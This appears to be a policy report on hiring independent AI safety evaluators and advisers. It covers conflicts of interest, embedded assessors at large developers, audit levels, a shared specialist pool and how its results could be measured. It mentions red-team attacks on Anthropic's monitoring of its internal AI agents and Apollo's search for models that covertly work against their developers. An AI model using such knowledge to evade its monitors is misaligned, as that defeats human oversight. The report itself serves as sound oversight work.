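Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

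The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The auditors' job was also simpler than testing an AI model. They knew how to measure smoke but had little reason to report what they found. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for reducing a checker's dependence on the client's money, but doesn't show how to deal with self-review or a lack of expertise.

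Random assignment would be hard to copy because it needs many auditors who can all do the same work, but repeat measurements are easier. If the evaluator saves its prompts and settings, another specialist can rerun part of the test and mark the answers again. If the evaluator marked 10% of the answers wrongly, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those errors. The invented company could probably buy this check for the price of a day's work. But a specialist who only repeats the test can't discover that it was the wrong test. This problem didn't arise in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on what to measure.

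### How advice and checking mix at large developers

In 2026, some of the largest developers began letting outsiders work inside them as embedded evaluators, with access closer to an employee's. METR ran the first pilot in March, according to Charnock and colleagues. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't known about.

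In September, Anthropic announced a longer partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also had a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A damaging finding by Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt sales of a product their colleagues promote. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict.

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs a good deal.

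| Assessor | What it does | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Analyses the inside of models to help monitor and correct training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it learns |
| Apollo Research | Looks for signs that models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
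| Transluce | Examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

In the terms used here, Goodfire is mostly an adviser. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Goodfire reportedly refused. Such an offer would be a serious conflict of interest for an auditor, but it matters much less for a contractor who helps to fix training runs. Readers who see four "assessors" on a list may wrongly assume that all four are checking OpenAI.

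Apollo's role is much closer to an independent evaluator's. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had accepted for a review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

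OpenAI keeps a lot of control over its outside assessors. In many cases it approves the members of their teams and chooses which staff they can talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that nobody had access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same report that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is doing an auditor's job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

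A check can also turn into advice. Transluce will report on weaknesses in OpenAI's tests, and the two organisations intend to arrange a second assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI has used Transluce's suggestions to improve the tests by then, Transluce will partly be reviewing its own ideas.

The invented company can avoid most of this by letting its evaluator describe faults in as much detail as it likes, but leaving repairs to the engineers and the adviser. For example, the evaluator could report that the monitor misses requests written in Welsh, but if it also designs the new monitor, someone else should test it. The company should also let the evaluator choose its own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods to reach a claim.

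### What a small developer could afford

Researchers have proposed much more ambitious checks than any developer has yet accepted. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to use confidential information to examine whole companies, and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper defines four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

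The lowest level matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for developers closest to the state of the art, and consider the top two not yet feasible. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the invented company may or may not qualify. Several of the authors work for organisations that developers could hire to do such work, including METR, Apollo and SaferAI. They know the work well, but they also stand to benefit from demand for it.

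Charnock and colleagues concentrate on embedded evaluators. They propose continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and as much access for evaluators as employees doing similar work have. The table below shows what some of these proposals might mean for the invented company, assuming an evaluator costs 1,000 euros a day.

| Proposal | Cost to the invented company | What it could do |
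|---|---|---|
| Continuous assessment | 440,000 euros a year for two people, or 2.2% of turnover | Buy a 20-day evaluation before release, for 40,000 euros |
| Investigations after serious incidents | Depends on the incident | Reserve five days a year for two people, for 10,000 euros |
| A detailed public report every quarter | Several weeks' work a year | Publish one report for each release |
| Evaluator's control over its report | Almost nothing | Adopt in full |
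| A reason for every refusal of access | A few hours | Adopt in full |
| Disclosure of financial ties | A few hours | Adopt in full |
| Conditions under which a finding expires | A few hours | Adopt in full |

The company can afford nearly all the terms that make evaluators independent, though not to have them on site all year. Large developers have far less excuse for refusing those terms, since cost can't be the reason.

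The company also loses less by giving up continuous assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose it mainly because large developers run powerful AI agents inside their own systems, and those systems change constantly. The systems at a company with 60 staff and one model change more slowly. But if its engineers start letting agents manage training runs or handle the weights, the company should ask the evaluator to examine that too.

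An expiry condition might state that the finding applies only to the version tested on 4 May without web search, and lapses if the company trains the model further. This stops the sales team from quoting an old evaluation to support a new product.

### When there aren't enough qualified people

A strict rule would forbid anyone who has advised a developer from checking it later. The main argument against this is that, with so few qualified people, small developers could end up with neither advice nor a check. Suppose three organisations in Europe can assess biological risk. One is fully booked by large developers, and another works for the AI Office and avoids private clients. The third can either advise the invented company, which leaves nobody to evaluate its model, or stay available to evaluate it, which leaves the company to write its assessment alone.

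The shortage seems real, but it varies between risks. The British contracts described earlier attracted many bidders for cyber testing but only one for more unusual work, so separating advice from evaluation may be easy for cyber offence and difficult for biology. The six large companies' promise to hire auditors will probably worsen the shortage, at least at first.

If the company could have only one kind of help, advice would probably reduce the risk more. An adviser can influence the choice of tests, the limits and the safeguards over several months, whereas an evaluator arrives near the end, when changes are expensive. But with advice alone, outsiders would learn less from the result, and nobody would check for the adviser's mistakes. That might be a tolerable compromise for a hosted model that the company can withdraw, but it is much harder to accept when the company wants to publish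 the weights.

Companies can also make the shortage worse by hiring an adviser before an evaluator. If the invented company hires the only available evaluator as its adviser and then says it couldn't find an evaluator, the AI Office might reasonably object that the company caused the problem itself. The company should look for an evaluator first, and then for an adviser who wouldn't have qualified as one. For example, a university virologist who has never tested a language model can't evaluate the company's model alone, but she can tell its engineers which step of an attack is hardest.

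The shortage is a good reason to be flexible about which organisations do the work, but not to let people certify what they wrote or to describe an adviser's opinion as independent. A report labelled "our adviser's view, which nobody independent has checked" is more useful than a certificate that readers will misunderstand.

### How well the compromises work

Four compromises could let a small number of specialists do both jobs without ignoring the conflict, but none fully addresses all three sources of bias.

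| Compromise | Self-review | Client's money | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams in one organisation | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| A cooling-off period | Helps only if the work has changed | Helps a little | Doesn't help |
| Disclosure | Warns readers | Warns readers | Warns readers |
| Pooled funding | Doesn't help | Helps a lot | Helps if the fund can require access |

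An organisation can have one team advise the developer and another evaluate the model. The evaluators didn't choose the tests, so they can review them afresh. But they may not want to embarrass their colleagues, and the organisation still earns both fees. The teams are also less separate in a small organisation, such as a non-profit with 12 staff, where the same director may approve both reports. The invented company should ask who signs the evaluation, whether that person has seen the advice, and whether anyone's pay depends on keeping the client.

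A cooling-off period is a gap between two roles. Brundage and colleagues want one whenever people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Developers also have reason to like these periods, because they worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. An organisation could also wait a year between advising a company and evaluating it. But if the company still uses the organisation's tests and limits after that year, the organisation would be reviewing its own work. It would be better to wait until someone else has revised that work. Waiting is also difficult for a company that releases a model every year and has only two organisations to choose from.

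Disclosure is the easiest of the four. AEF-1 includes questions about conflicts of interest and testing conditions, and the invented company could ask its evaluator to answer them in its published report. Outsiders know from SecureBio's answers that it had four days to test Astra. But disclosure doesn't make anyone less biased, and it only helps readers who know how much to discount the result. Most of the invented company's customers won't know. The AI Office is a better audience because it can ask further questions.

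Pooled funding is the closest of the four to the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this contribution would be roughly 10 to 50 million dollars for each of the largest companies.

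At that rate, the invented company would owe 8,750 euros on its 17.5 million euros of training costs, less than a quarter of the price of a 20-day evaluation. The fund would therefore work for small developers only if large ones subsidised them. Large developers might agree, because an accident at a small company could damage the whole industry, but they might also object to paying for a competitor's safety assessment. They would need to stay out of the fund's choice of assessors, or the conflict of interest would move from the single client to the fund.

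A small company can copy part of this without waiting for a fund. At the invented company, the non-executive director, rather than the head of research, could choose the evaluator. The company could also pay the whole fee to a lawyer before testing starts, with instructions to release it when the report arrives, whatever it concludes. The money would still come from the company, but managers couldn't withhold it after a bad result.

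### Choosing between two qualified organisations

Suppose the invented company now wants to add web search to its model, which means reassessing the biological risk. It finds only two qualified organisations. The larger has 15 staff, has tested a dozen language models, and helps developers write frameworks. The smaller consists of two biosecurity researchers who know the subject very well but have tested only three models.

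The larger organisation offers one team to advise the company and another to evaluate it. The company would need only one contract and would get experienced people for both jobs, but the organisation would be judging its own advice even though another is available.

The company would do better to hire the two researchers as advisers and the larger organisation as the evaluator. As advisers, the researchers will work with the company's engineers, who can make up for their limited experience of testing models. An evaluator can't rely on the engineers in the same way, so it needs more technical skill. The company loses the larger organisation's advice, but it can still read any methods the organisation has published.

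If the larger organisation had already written the company's framework, the roles would have to change. The company could keep the larger organisation as its adviser, and the two researchers could evaluate the model with a separate firm of testing engineers. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams like this where no single organisation has all the skills.

The company then needs a few rules so that the roles stay separate:

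- The non-executive director signs the evaluator's contract and receives its report at the same time as the managers.
- The evaluator chooses its own tests before it reads the advisers' conclusions.
- The advisers answer factual questions but do not comment on the draft report, except to correct errors of fact in writing.
- The evaluator reports faults and later tests the repairs, but doesn't design them.

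The evaluator might find that web search lets a novice get past a step that the advisers thought the safeguards blocked. The head of research could then ask the advisers to explain why the evaluator is wrong. The advisers may be right, but the managers shouldn't release the feature just because the experts disagree. The evaluator and the advisers can agree on a test that would settle the question, as the company did when its adviser and head of research disagreed about the weights.

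Suppose the larger organisation withdraws three weeks before testing because a big developer has offered it more work. The company shouldn't use its two advisers as evaluators instead. It can ask the AI Office for help and contact anyone else who answered its public call. If it still can't find an evaluator, it can rely on the Code's exception, state in the model report that no independent evaluator tested this risk, and allow a wider safety margin. It could then offer web search only to customers it has vetted, and open it to everyone else once an evaluator has tested it.

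## Running a shared specialist pool and measuring its results

Few small developers could keep a virologist, a cyber specialist and a social scientist busy all year. A shared pool could employ these specialists and assign them to one developer after another. No such pool seems to exist yet for severe AI risks, so anyone designing one would have to borrow ideas from advice services in other fields.

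### From first request to handover

A developer would apply with a short form and an hour's call. The invented company would describe its model's training compute and data, the tools the model can use, the tests so far and the release plan. The pool shouldn't rely on the applicant to say what help it needs, because a developer that has never thought about biology won't ask for a biologist. Similarly, some applicants to the AI and Digital Hub, an advice service run by four British regulators that cooperate through a forum called the DRCF, didn't know the rules well enough to know what to ask, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025).

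The pool would then rank applications by risk. It should consider how much harm the model could do, whether the developer could reverse the release, and how much difference advice could still make. Suppose three developers apply in the same week and the pool has one open place. The invented company plans to publish its weights in 20 weeks, a biology start-up will begin training on viral sequences in a month, and a third firm has adapted a small model to draft contracts. The pool could give the place to the invented company and lend the start-up a biosecurity specialist for two days now, because training data is much easier to change before training. It could send the third firm a template and a list of warning signs.

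Next, the pool matches specialists to the model's risks and checks for conflicts of interest. Specialists need only the developer's name and the type of risk for this check, so those with a conflict never see the developer's secrets. The pool also creates a conflict when one virologist helps two competitors in the same year, as may happen. Both competitors should know this, and the pool should keep their records separate. Specialists who advise a developer shouldn't evaluate its model later, for the reasons given in the previous section.

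A lead adviser stays with the developer throughout. She needs to know how the parts of an assessment fit together and when to call a specialist, but she doesn't have to be an expert in any one risk. Specialists come in for limited tasks, such as writing scenarios or attacking a safeguard. Without a lead adviser, each specialist would have to learn about the model from scratch, and nobody would notice if two of them made different assumptions about it.

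The Hub similarly had one regulator lead the work on each reply. But every regulator involved had to approve the draft, and their different approval procedures contributed to delays. A pool could let the lead adviser approve routine advice alone and ask for a second specialist's opinion only on findings that could determine whether a model is released.

Before the specialists leave, the developer's engineer should run the main tests while they watch without helping. The pool hands over the test scripts and a list of unanswered questions, and names someone the engineer can call. The lead adviser returns after six months to see what the company still does, then closes the case. A substantial change to the model would reopen it.

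### How many developers twelve specialists could help

The following sum is only an illustration. Suppose each developer needs help with the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, and each risk takes three specialists 20 days:

4 risks × 3 specialists × 20 days = 240 person-days per developer

A pool of twelve specialists, three for each risk, who each work 200 days a year supplies:

12 × 200 = 2,400 person-days a year

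That is enough for ten developers if every day goes to client work. Specialists also spend time on training, travel, updating tests and waiting for developers who aren't ready. If 70% of their time goes to clients, they supply 1,680 days, enough for seven developers.

The pool is more fragile than it looks from the total. If one of the three biology specialists leaves, the pool loses only a twelfth of its staff, but the other two supply just 280 days of client work a year. Each developer needs 60 days of biology, so the pool can then fully assess only four developers. A conflict of interest that rules out one specialist has the same effect for that client. A pool should therefore keep a few outside specialists on call for the scarcest subjects.

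The calculation also leaves out the lead advisers. If each developer needs 60 days of a lead adviser's time, seven developers need 420 days, which takes three more people at the same 70%. If each of the 15 staff costs 1,000 euros per working day, the pool costs 3 million euros a year. That is about 430,000 euros per developer, or just over 2% of the invented company's turnover.

Figures for evaluators' total staff and budgets in 2026 are hard to find, but individual projects give some idea of scale. Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI will work about 500 days in all, enough for two developers in the illustration. Koivula and Tlaie describe many assessment organisations as relatively small, and charitable support for them as unpredictable and too limited. Imperial College London found that skills gaps and a lack of long-term funding limit the supply of AI assurance even in British defence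 and security, a field with large public budgets. A new pool might therefore find it harder to recruit twelve specialists than to pay them, and hiring them could leave existing evaluators short of staff.

### What shared tests and templates save

A pool can reuse much of its work. If specialists spend eight of their 20 days building tests, and half of that work serves the next developer as well, each specialist needs only 16 days. The requirement falls from 240 to 192 person-days, and the pool can help eight developers a year instead of seven.

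The pool can reuse questions about the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, because those steps are the same whichever model a person uses, but it can't reuse scenarios that depend on a company's tools and customers. Shared questions also need protection, because one developer could spoil them for the rest by leaking them or training on them. A serious flaw in the pool's biology test would carry over to every client's assessment, so an outside specialist should check the shared tests every year.

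Templates save less of the expert work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tried out a step-by-step AI assessment in 21 government agencies, and users still had to consult relevant experts to complete it. More than half of the survey responses rated the process useful, according to the agency's *Context, data and rationale*, but participants found the risk assessment challenging. A pool's template could save the invented company a week of choosing headings, but the managers would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

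### Who should pay

| Source of money | Advantage | Main weakness | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Can support unprofitable work for years | Slow to start, and clients may fear the regulator | Separate management and records |
| Large AI companies | Have the money, and suffer if an accident damages the industry | Could influence who gets help, or learn about competitors | An independent board that chooses clients and staff |
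| Charities | Can start quickly and try new methods | May stop after a year or two | Grants that cover several years |
| Developers' fees | Grow with demand | Exclude poorer firms and reward pleasing the client | Fees that depend on income and never on results |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start their proposed fund for independent assessments by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. A similar fund could also pay for advice if it kept separate budgets and teams for advice and assessment. At the low end of their estimate, one of the largest companies would contribute 10 million dollars a year. One year's contribution would run the illustrative pool for more than two years.

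The first stage should be free, since the developers who know least about a risk are the least likely to pay to learn about it. Charging for later work would discourage firms that want to publicize their use of the pool but won't assign an engineer to work with it. The pool could offer everyone a free day of advice, then charge the invented company perhaps a fifth of the full cost (86,000 euros) and a company with rich investors the full amount.

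Even generous subsidies can go unused. The British government set aside £7.4 million to help small firms pay for AI training but awarded only £381,096, about 5%. Only 181 of the 327 successful applicants claimed any money, according to the UK government's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund*. A pool should therefore start with a few specialists and hire more as developers ask for them.

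### Free safety advice from a regulator

The closest public precedent is the On-Site Consultation Program of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. Since 1975 the programme has sent safety consultants to small and medium-sized businesses that ask for them. The visits are free and confidential. State agencies or universities run the programme, and OSHA pays most of the cost.

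The programme's consultants helped an average of 22,970 workplaces a year over eight fairly typical years between 2012 and 2022, according to OSHA (2023). More than half had 25 employees or fewer. The consultants found about 101,000 serious or imminent hazards a year, or between four and five per workplace. OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* page gives a current figure of about 20,000 visits a year.

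The consultants can't fine anyone, but an employer who asks for a visit must commit to correcting every serious hazard the consultants find, by an agreed date. The federal rule, OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement*, gives the consultants their own managers and normally prevents OSHA's inspectors from seeing who asked for help or what the consultants found. The main exceptions are for employers who fail to remove an imminent danger or correct a serious hazard.

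The rule also keeps the employer responsible. If a consultant misses a hazard and an inspector later finds it, the employer can't use the consultant's mistake as a defence. But an employer who shows the inspector the consultant's report and is following its advice in good faith may get the minimum penalty. Employers who correct all the hazards and build a good safety programme can also earn at least a year without routine inspections, although OSHA still investigates deaths, imminent dangers and formal complaints.

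### Whether the visits prevent injuries

OSHA estimates that the programme could prevent 8,791 injuries a year and bring benefits worth $1.48 billion. For these figures, it assumed that a visit would cut injuries by 25% in the first year. It based this on research into workplace safety programmes in general because, as it acknowledged in 2023, no empirical study had examined this programme's effect on injuries. The benefits would halve if the true cut were 12.5%.

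OSHA made a second estimate from the number of hazards removed, and got 10,107 injuries prevented. It assumed that removing ten hazards prevents one injury, a ratio it derived from a scheme in Maine in the 1990s. Injuries fell there, but OSHA notes that changes to the state's compensation system might explain some of the fall. The similarity of the two estimates shouldn't give us much confidence, because neither comes from tracking what happened after the visits.

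Researchers in Washington State came closer to a direct test. They matched ten years of inspections and consultations with injury records from stable firms that had one site and at least ten full-time employees, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *OSHA Enforcement Activity Reduces Claims Incidence Rate* (2014). The department considers the results strong evidence that its inspections and consultations reduce injury claims. The researchers' own summary, in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, is more cautious about consultations. It attributes a significant reduction in claims to enforcement, but concludes only that similar results after consultations "may also exist". Some of the department's yearly analyses of firms that had only consultations found no significant change, partly because there were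 few such visits to study.

As with G42, firms that ask for help might have done better anyway. The evidence for combining advice with enforcement is somewhat stronger. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* describes two studies in which firms took more safety measures when managers had a consultation after an inspection. A pool for AI developers might also achieve more where a regulator can check the model.

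### Should the pool keep dangerous findings secret?

Confidentiality is harder to defend at an AI company than in a workshop. A model that helps someone build a weapon threatens strangers who don't know it exists, whereas an unguarded saw mainly threatens the workers, who can see it and complain.

Developers still have good reasons to want secrecy. If everything they told an adviser could reach a regulator, they would share their best results and leave out the worrying ones. Some might not ask for help at all. Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it could also help an attacker.

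Requiring clients to fix serious faults is a reasonable compromise. At intake, the hypothetical company would agree to fix any serious fault by a set date, and before release if it planned to publish the weights. The pool would keep the finding private while the company worked on the fault, and a specialist would test the repair. If the company refused or missed the date, the pool would tell the authorities. The pool could also publish a yearly summary of the faults its specialists found, without naming clients.

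This might put some developers off. OSHA still carries out about 20,000 visits a year under a similar duty, but American employers face inspections whether or not they ask for advice, so a visit helps them avoid trouble. A developer outside the EU's systemic-risk rules may have no inspection to fear. A funder would have to offer it something else, such as free computing for the tests or help getting insurance. Even so, it would be hard to justify using public money to discover a severe danger and then saying nothing while the developer published the weights.

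The pool would also need to define "serious" in advance, because two biosecurity specialists may disagree about the same test result, whereas OSHA's consultants can refer to detailed safety standards. For the invented company, reaching a limit in its own framework could automatically count as serious, as could any fault that two specialists independently considered serious.

### The EU's scientific panel has a different job

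The EU already has a shared group of AI experts, but they work for the authorities. Article 68 of the AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission planned for up to 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as how to evaluate a model and whether it poses systemic risk, and can alert the AI Office to dangers.

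A small developer can't ask the panel to review its tests or help with its model report. Members have to be independent of AI providers, so an expert who spent half the year advising the invented company would be a poor choice for the panel. The panel and the pool would therefore compete for some of the same people. They could still share general knowledge. For example, the panel could publish guidance on what a good biology test looks like, and the pool could report which parts small developers found impossible to follow.

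### What AI support schemes have achieved

Singapore has matched companies with AI testers on a larger scale than anyone has tried for severe risks. In early 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation (2025), the government-owned non-profit that ran it. About half the participants were based in Singapore. The organisations included hospitals, banks and an airport, and the tested systems did jobs such as summarising medical reports and answering passengers' questions.

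Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, most commonly inaccurate answers, breaches of industry rules and offensive or harmful content. Many pairs needed only 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. At eight hours a day, that is about 6 to 12 person-days, compared with 240 in the illustration. Most of the testers used a few hundred test cases. They had trouble getting access to data and systems, and found human experts in high demand, as a pool for severe risks probably would.

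The foundation studied how the participants chose and ran the tests, and published the lessons. It didn't ask to see the test results. That made it easier for companies to take part, but it means outsiders can't tell how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation (2026)). The organisers introduce companies to testers and give free guidance, but the testers may charge. The scheme covers applications, not the models they are built on, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). The invented company therefore couldn't enter its model, but a customer that had built a chatbot on it could enter the chatbot. In May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit AI testers, which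 might one day help a pool choose its staff.

Britain's AI and Digital Hub gave advice on regulation and did no testing. In the year from April 2024 it received 30 applications, mostly from small or very small businesses. Nine got full support and 11 got partial support. The regulators spent £1,269,248, including set-up costs, or about £63,000 for each business they helped. Some of the money paid for marketing, an evaluation and published case studies that other firms could use.

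The Hub aimed to reply within eight weeks, but full replies took between 93 and 169 days. Even the fastest would have taken 13 of the 18 weeks in the invented company's timetable. An independent evaluation recommended sorting questions by topic and separating simple ones from complex ones. A specialist pool should do the same, because a developer that only wants to know which benchmark to use shouldn't wait behind one that needs a full biology assessment.

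The evaluators relied on documents, interviews and feedback. Businesses said they understood the rules better, felt more confident, and saved time and money, and one decided to make Britain a priority market. These are useful results for a scheme meant to encourage innovation. But a safety adviser sometimes has to make a client less confident, so a funder can't judge a specialist pool by how its clients feel.

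### Trials of consulting for small firms

Economists have tested ordinary business advice much more rigorously, by randomly choosing which firms receive it so that more motivated firms don't distort the comparison.

Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 firms in Mexico and offered 150 of them a year of subsidised consulting, with visits of about four hours a week. Productivity and return on assets rose. Five years later, the firms offered consulting had about 50% more employees than the others, according to social security records.

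*Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared four kinds of help among 753 small firms in Nigeria. These were classes for owners, a personal consultant, help hiring a worker with marketing or finance skills, and help paying an outside firm to do that work. Over two years, hiring a worker and using an outside firm both worked better than classes and at least as well as consulting, for half the cost of consulting.

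*Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2022) compared individual and group advice for 159 Colombian makers of car parts. Some firms had a consultant to themselves, some shared one with a small group of other firms, and the rest formed the comparison group. Both kinds of advice improved management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, but group advice cost about a third as much. Firms that shared a consultant also grew, whereas individual advice had smaller and less certain effects on growth.

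These trials measured business practices and results such as sales, profits and jobs, not catastrophic risk, so we can't assume that advice on severe risks would work equally well. A firm that takes bad marketing advice will probably see its sales fall, but a developer that takes bad advice on biological risk may see nothing wrong for years.

The trials are still useful for designing a pool. The Colombian result suggests teaching developers together when they share a problem. A specialist could teach engineers from seven companies how to draw out a model's full ability in one two-day course, instead of spending 14 days teaching them separately. Each company should then discuss its own models' weaknesses in private, since the companies may be competitors and the details could be dangerous.

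The Nigerian result is a reason not to try to turn every engineer into a biosecurity expert. It may be cheaper and better for the pool's virologist to choose the tests each time. But while a small firm can judge a hired marketer by the customers she brings in, the invented company has no similar way to judge the virologist, so its staff still need to know enough to judge the work itself.

### Why counting documents misleads

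A pool can easily count the safety frameworks and model reports it helped to write, but that count misses its effect on developers' decisions. Suppose one pool helps ten developers produce reports in a year, and none of them changes its plans. Another helps with only four reports, but persuades two developers to keep dangerous weights private and a third to abandon a model. The second pool's most valuable work is missing from the count, because the abandoned model never gets a report.

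If funding depends on how many documents specialists produce, they have a reason to choose easy clients and copy old text. Counting the faults they find is better but has a similar weakness, because a specialist could report 40 trivial faults and miss a serious one.

A funder also cannot judge the pool by counting the disasters it prevents. Suppose each of seven developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the pool halves that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.07 to 0.035. That reduction could be very valuable, but there would probably be no catastrophes with or without the pool. OSHA has a milder version of this problem, since existing studies of workplace safety are too small to detect a difference in deaths.

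### Measures a funder could use

A funder can record which decisions change. Before the advisers arrive, a company's managers write down their release date, planned safeguards and limits, and the funder keeps a copy. Afterwards, someone outside the pool compares these plans with what the company did and asks why any of them changed. At the invented company, the original plan would be to publish the weights, and the outcome would be a hosted release after the biology test reached its limit. A developer with a good plan may rightly change nothing, so the funder shouldn't set a target for the number of changes.

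Later independent tests can show what the advisers missed. An evaluator from outside the pool spends the same number of days on each client's model and counts the serious faults missing from the developer's own assessment. If evaluators find one such fault per model among the pool's clients and three per model among similar developers that had no help, the pool is probably useful. A result of zero is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have missed the same faults.

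The funder can also give a developer's staff a realistic but invented model report containing ten deliberate mistakes, such as testing the wrong version, counting refusals as inability, or raising a limit after seeing the score. If the staff find three of the ten before the advisers come and eight in a different report afterwards, they have probably learned to question an assessment. The pool's own specialists should take the test too, because they review each other's work. Both groups should know that such tests happen, but the advisers mustn't see the reports beforehand, because they could teach the answers.

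The funder should check which skills remain six months after the advisers leave. The developer's engineer tests a new version of the model without help, and a specialist repeats part of the work. If the model scores 20 points lower in the engineer's test than in the specialist's because she gave it too little time, the company still needs help with elicitation. The head of research could also explain the argument for release again, as in the rehearsal described earlier. Staff often leave small companies, so the funder should test whoever now does the job.

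If more developers apply than the pool can help, the funder could use the economists' method. The pool would take the most dangerous cases first, then choose by lottery among applicants with similar risks. Applicants who lost the lottery could have the first places the following year and serve as a comparison group until then. If each group had seven developers, and scores on the planted-error test typically varied by two points between companies, the funder could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was at least about three errors out of ten. It would have to combine several years of results to detect a smaller one.

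These measurements needn't cost much. An independent 20-day test of each of the seven clients takes 140 days and costs 140,000 euros at the rate used earlier, less than 5% of the pool's annual budget. The pool's designers should include the measurements from the start, because nobody can later record what the managers had planned.
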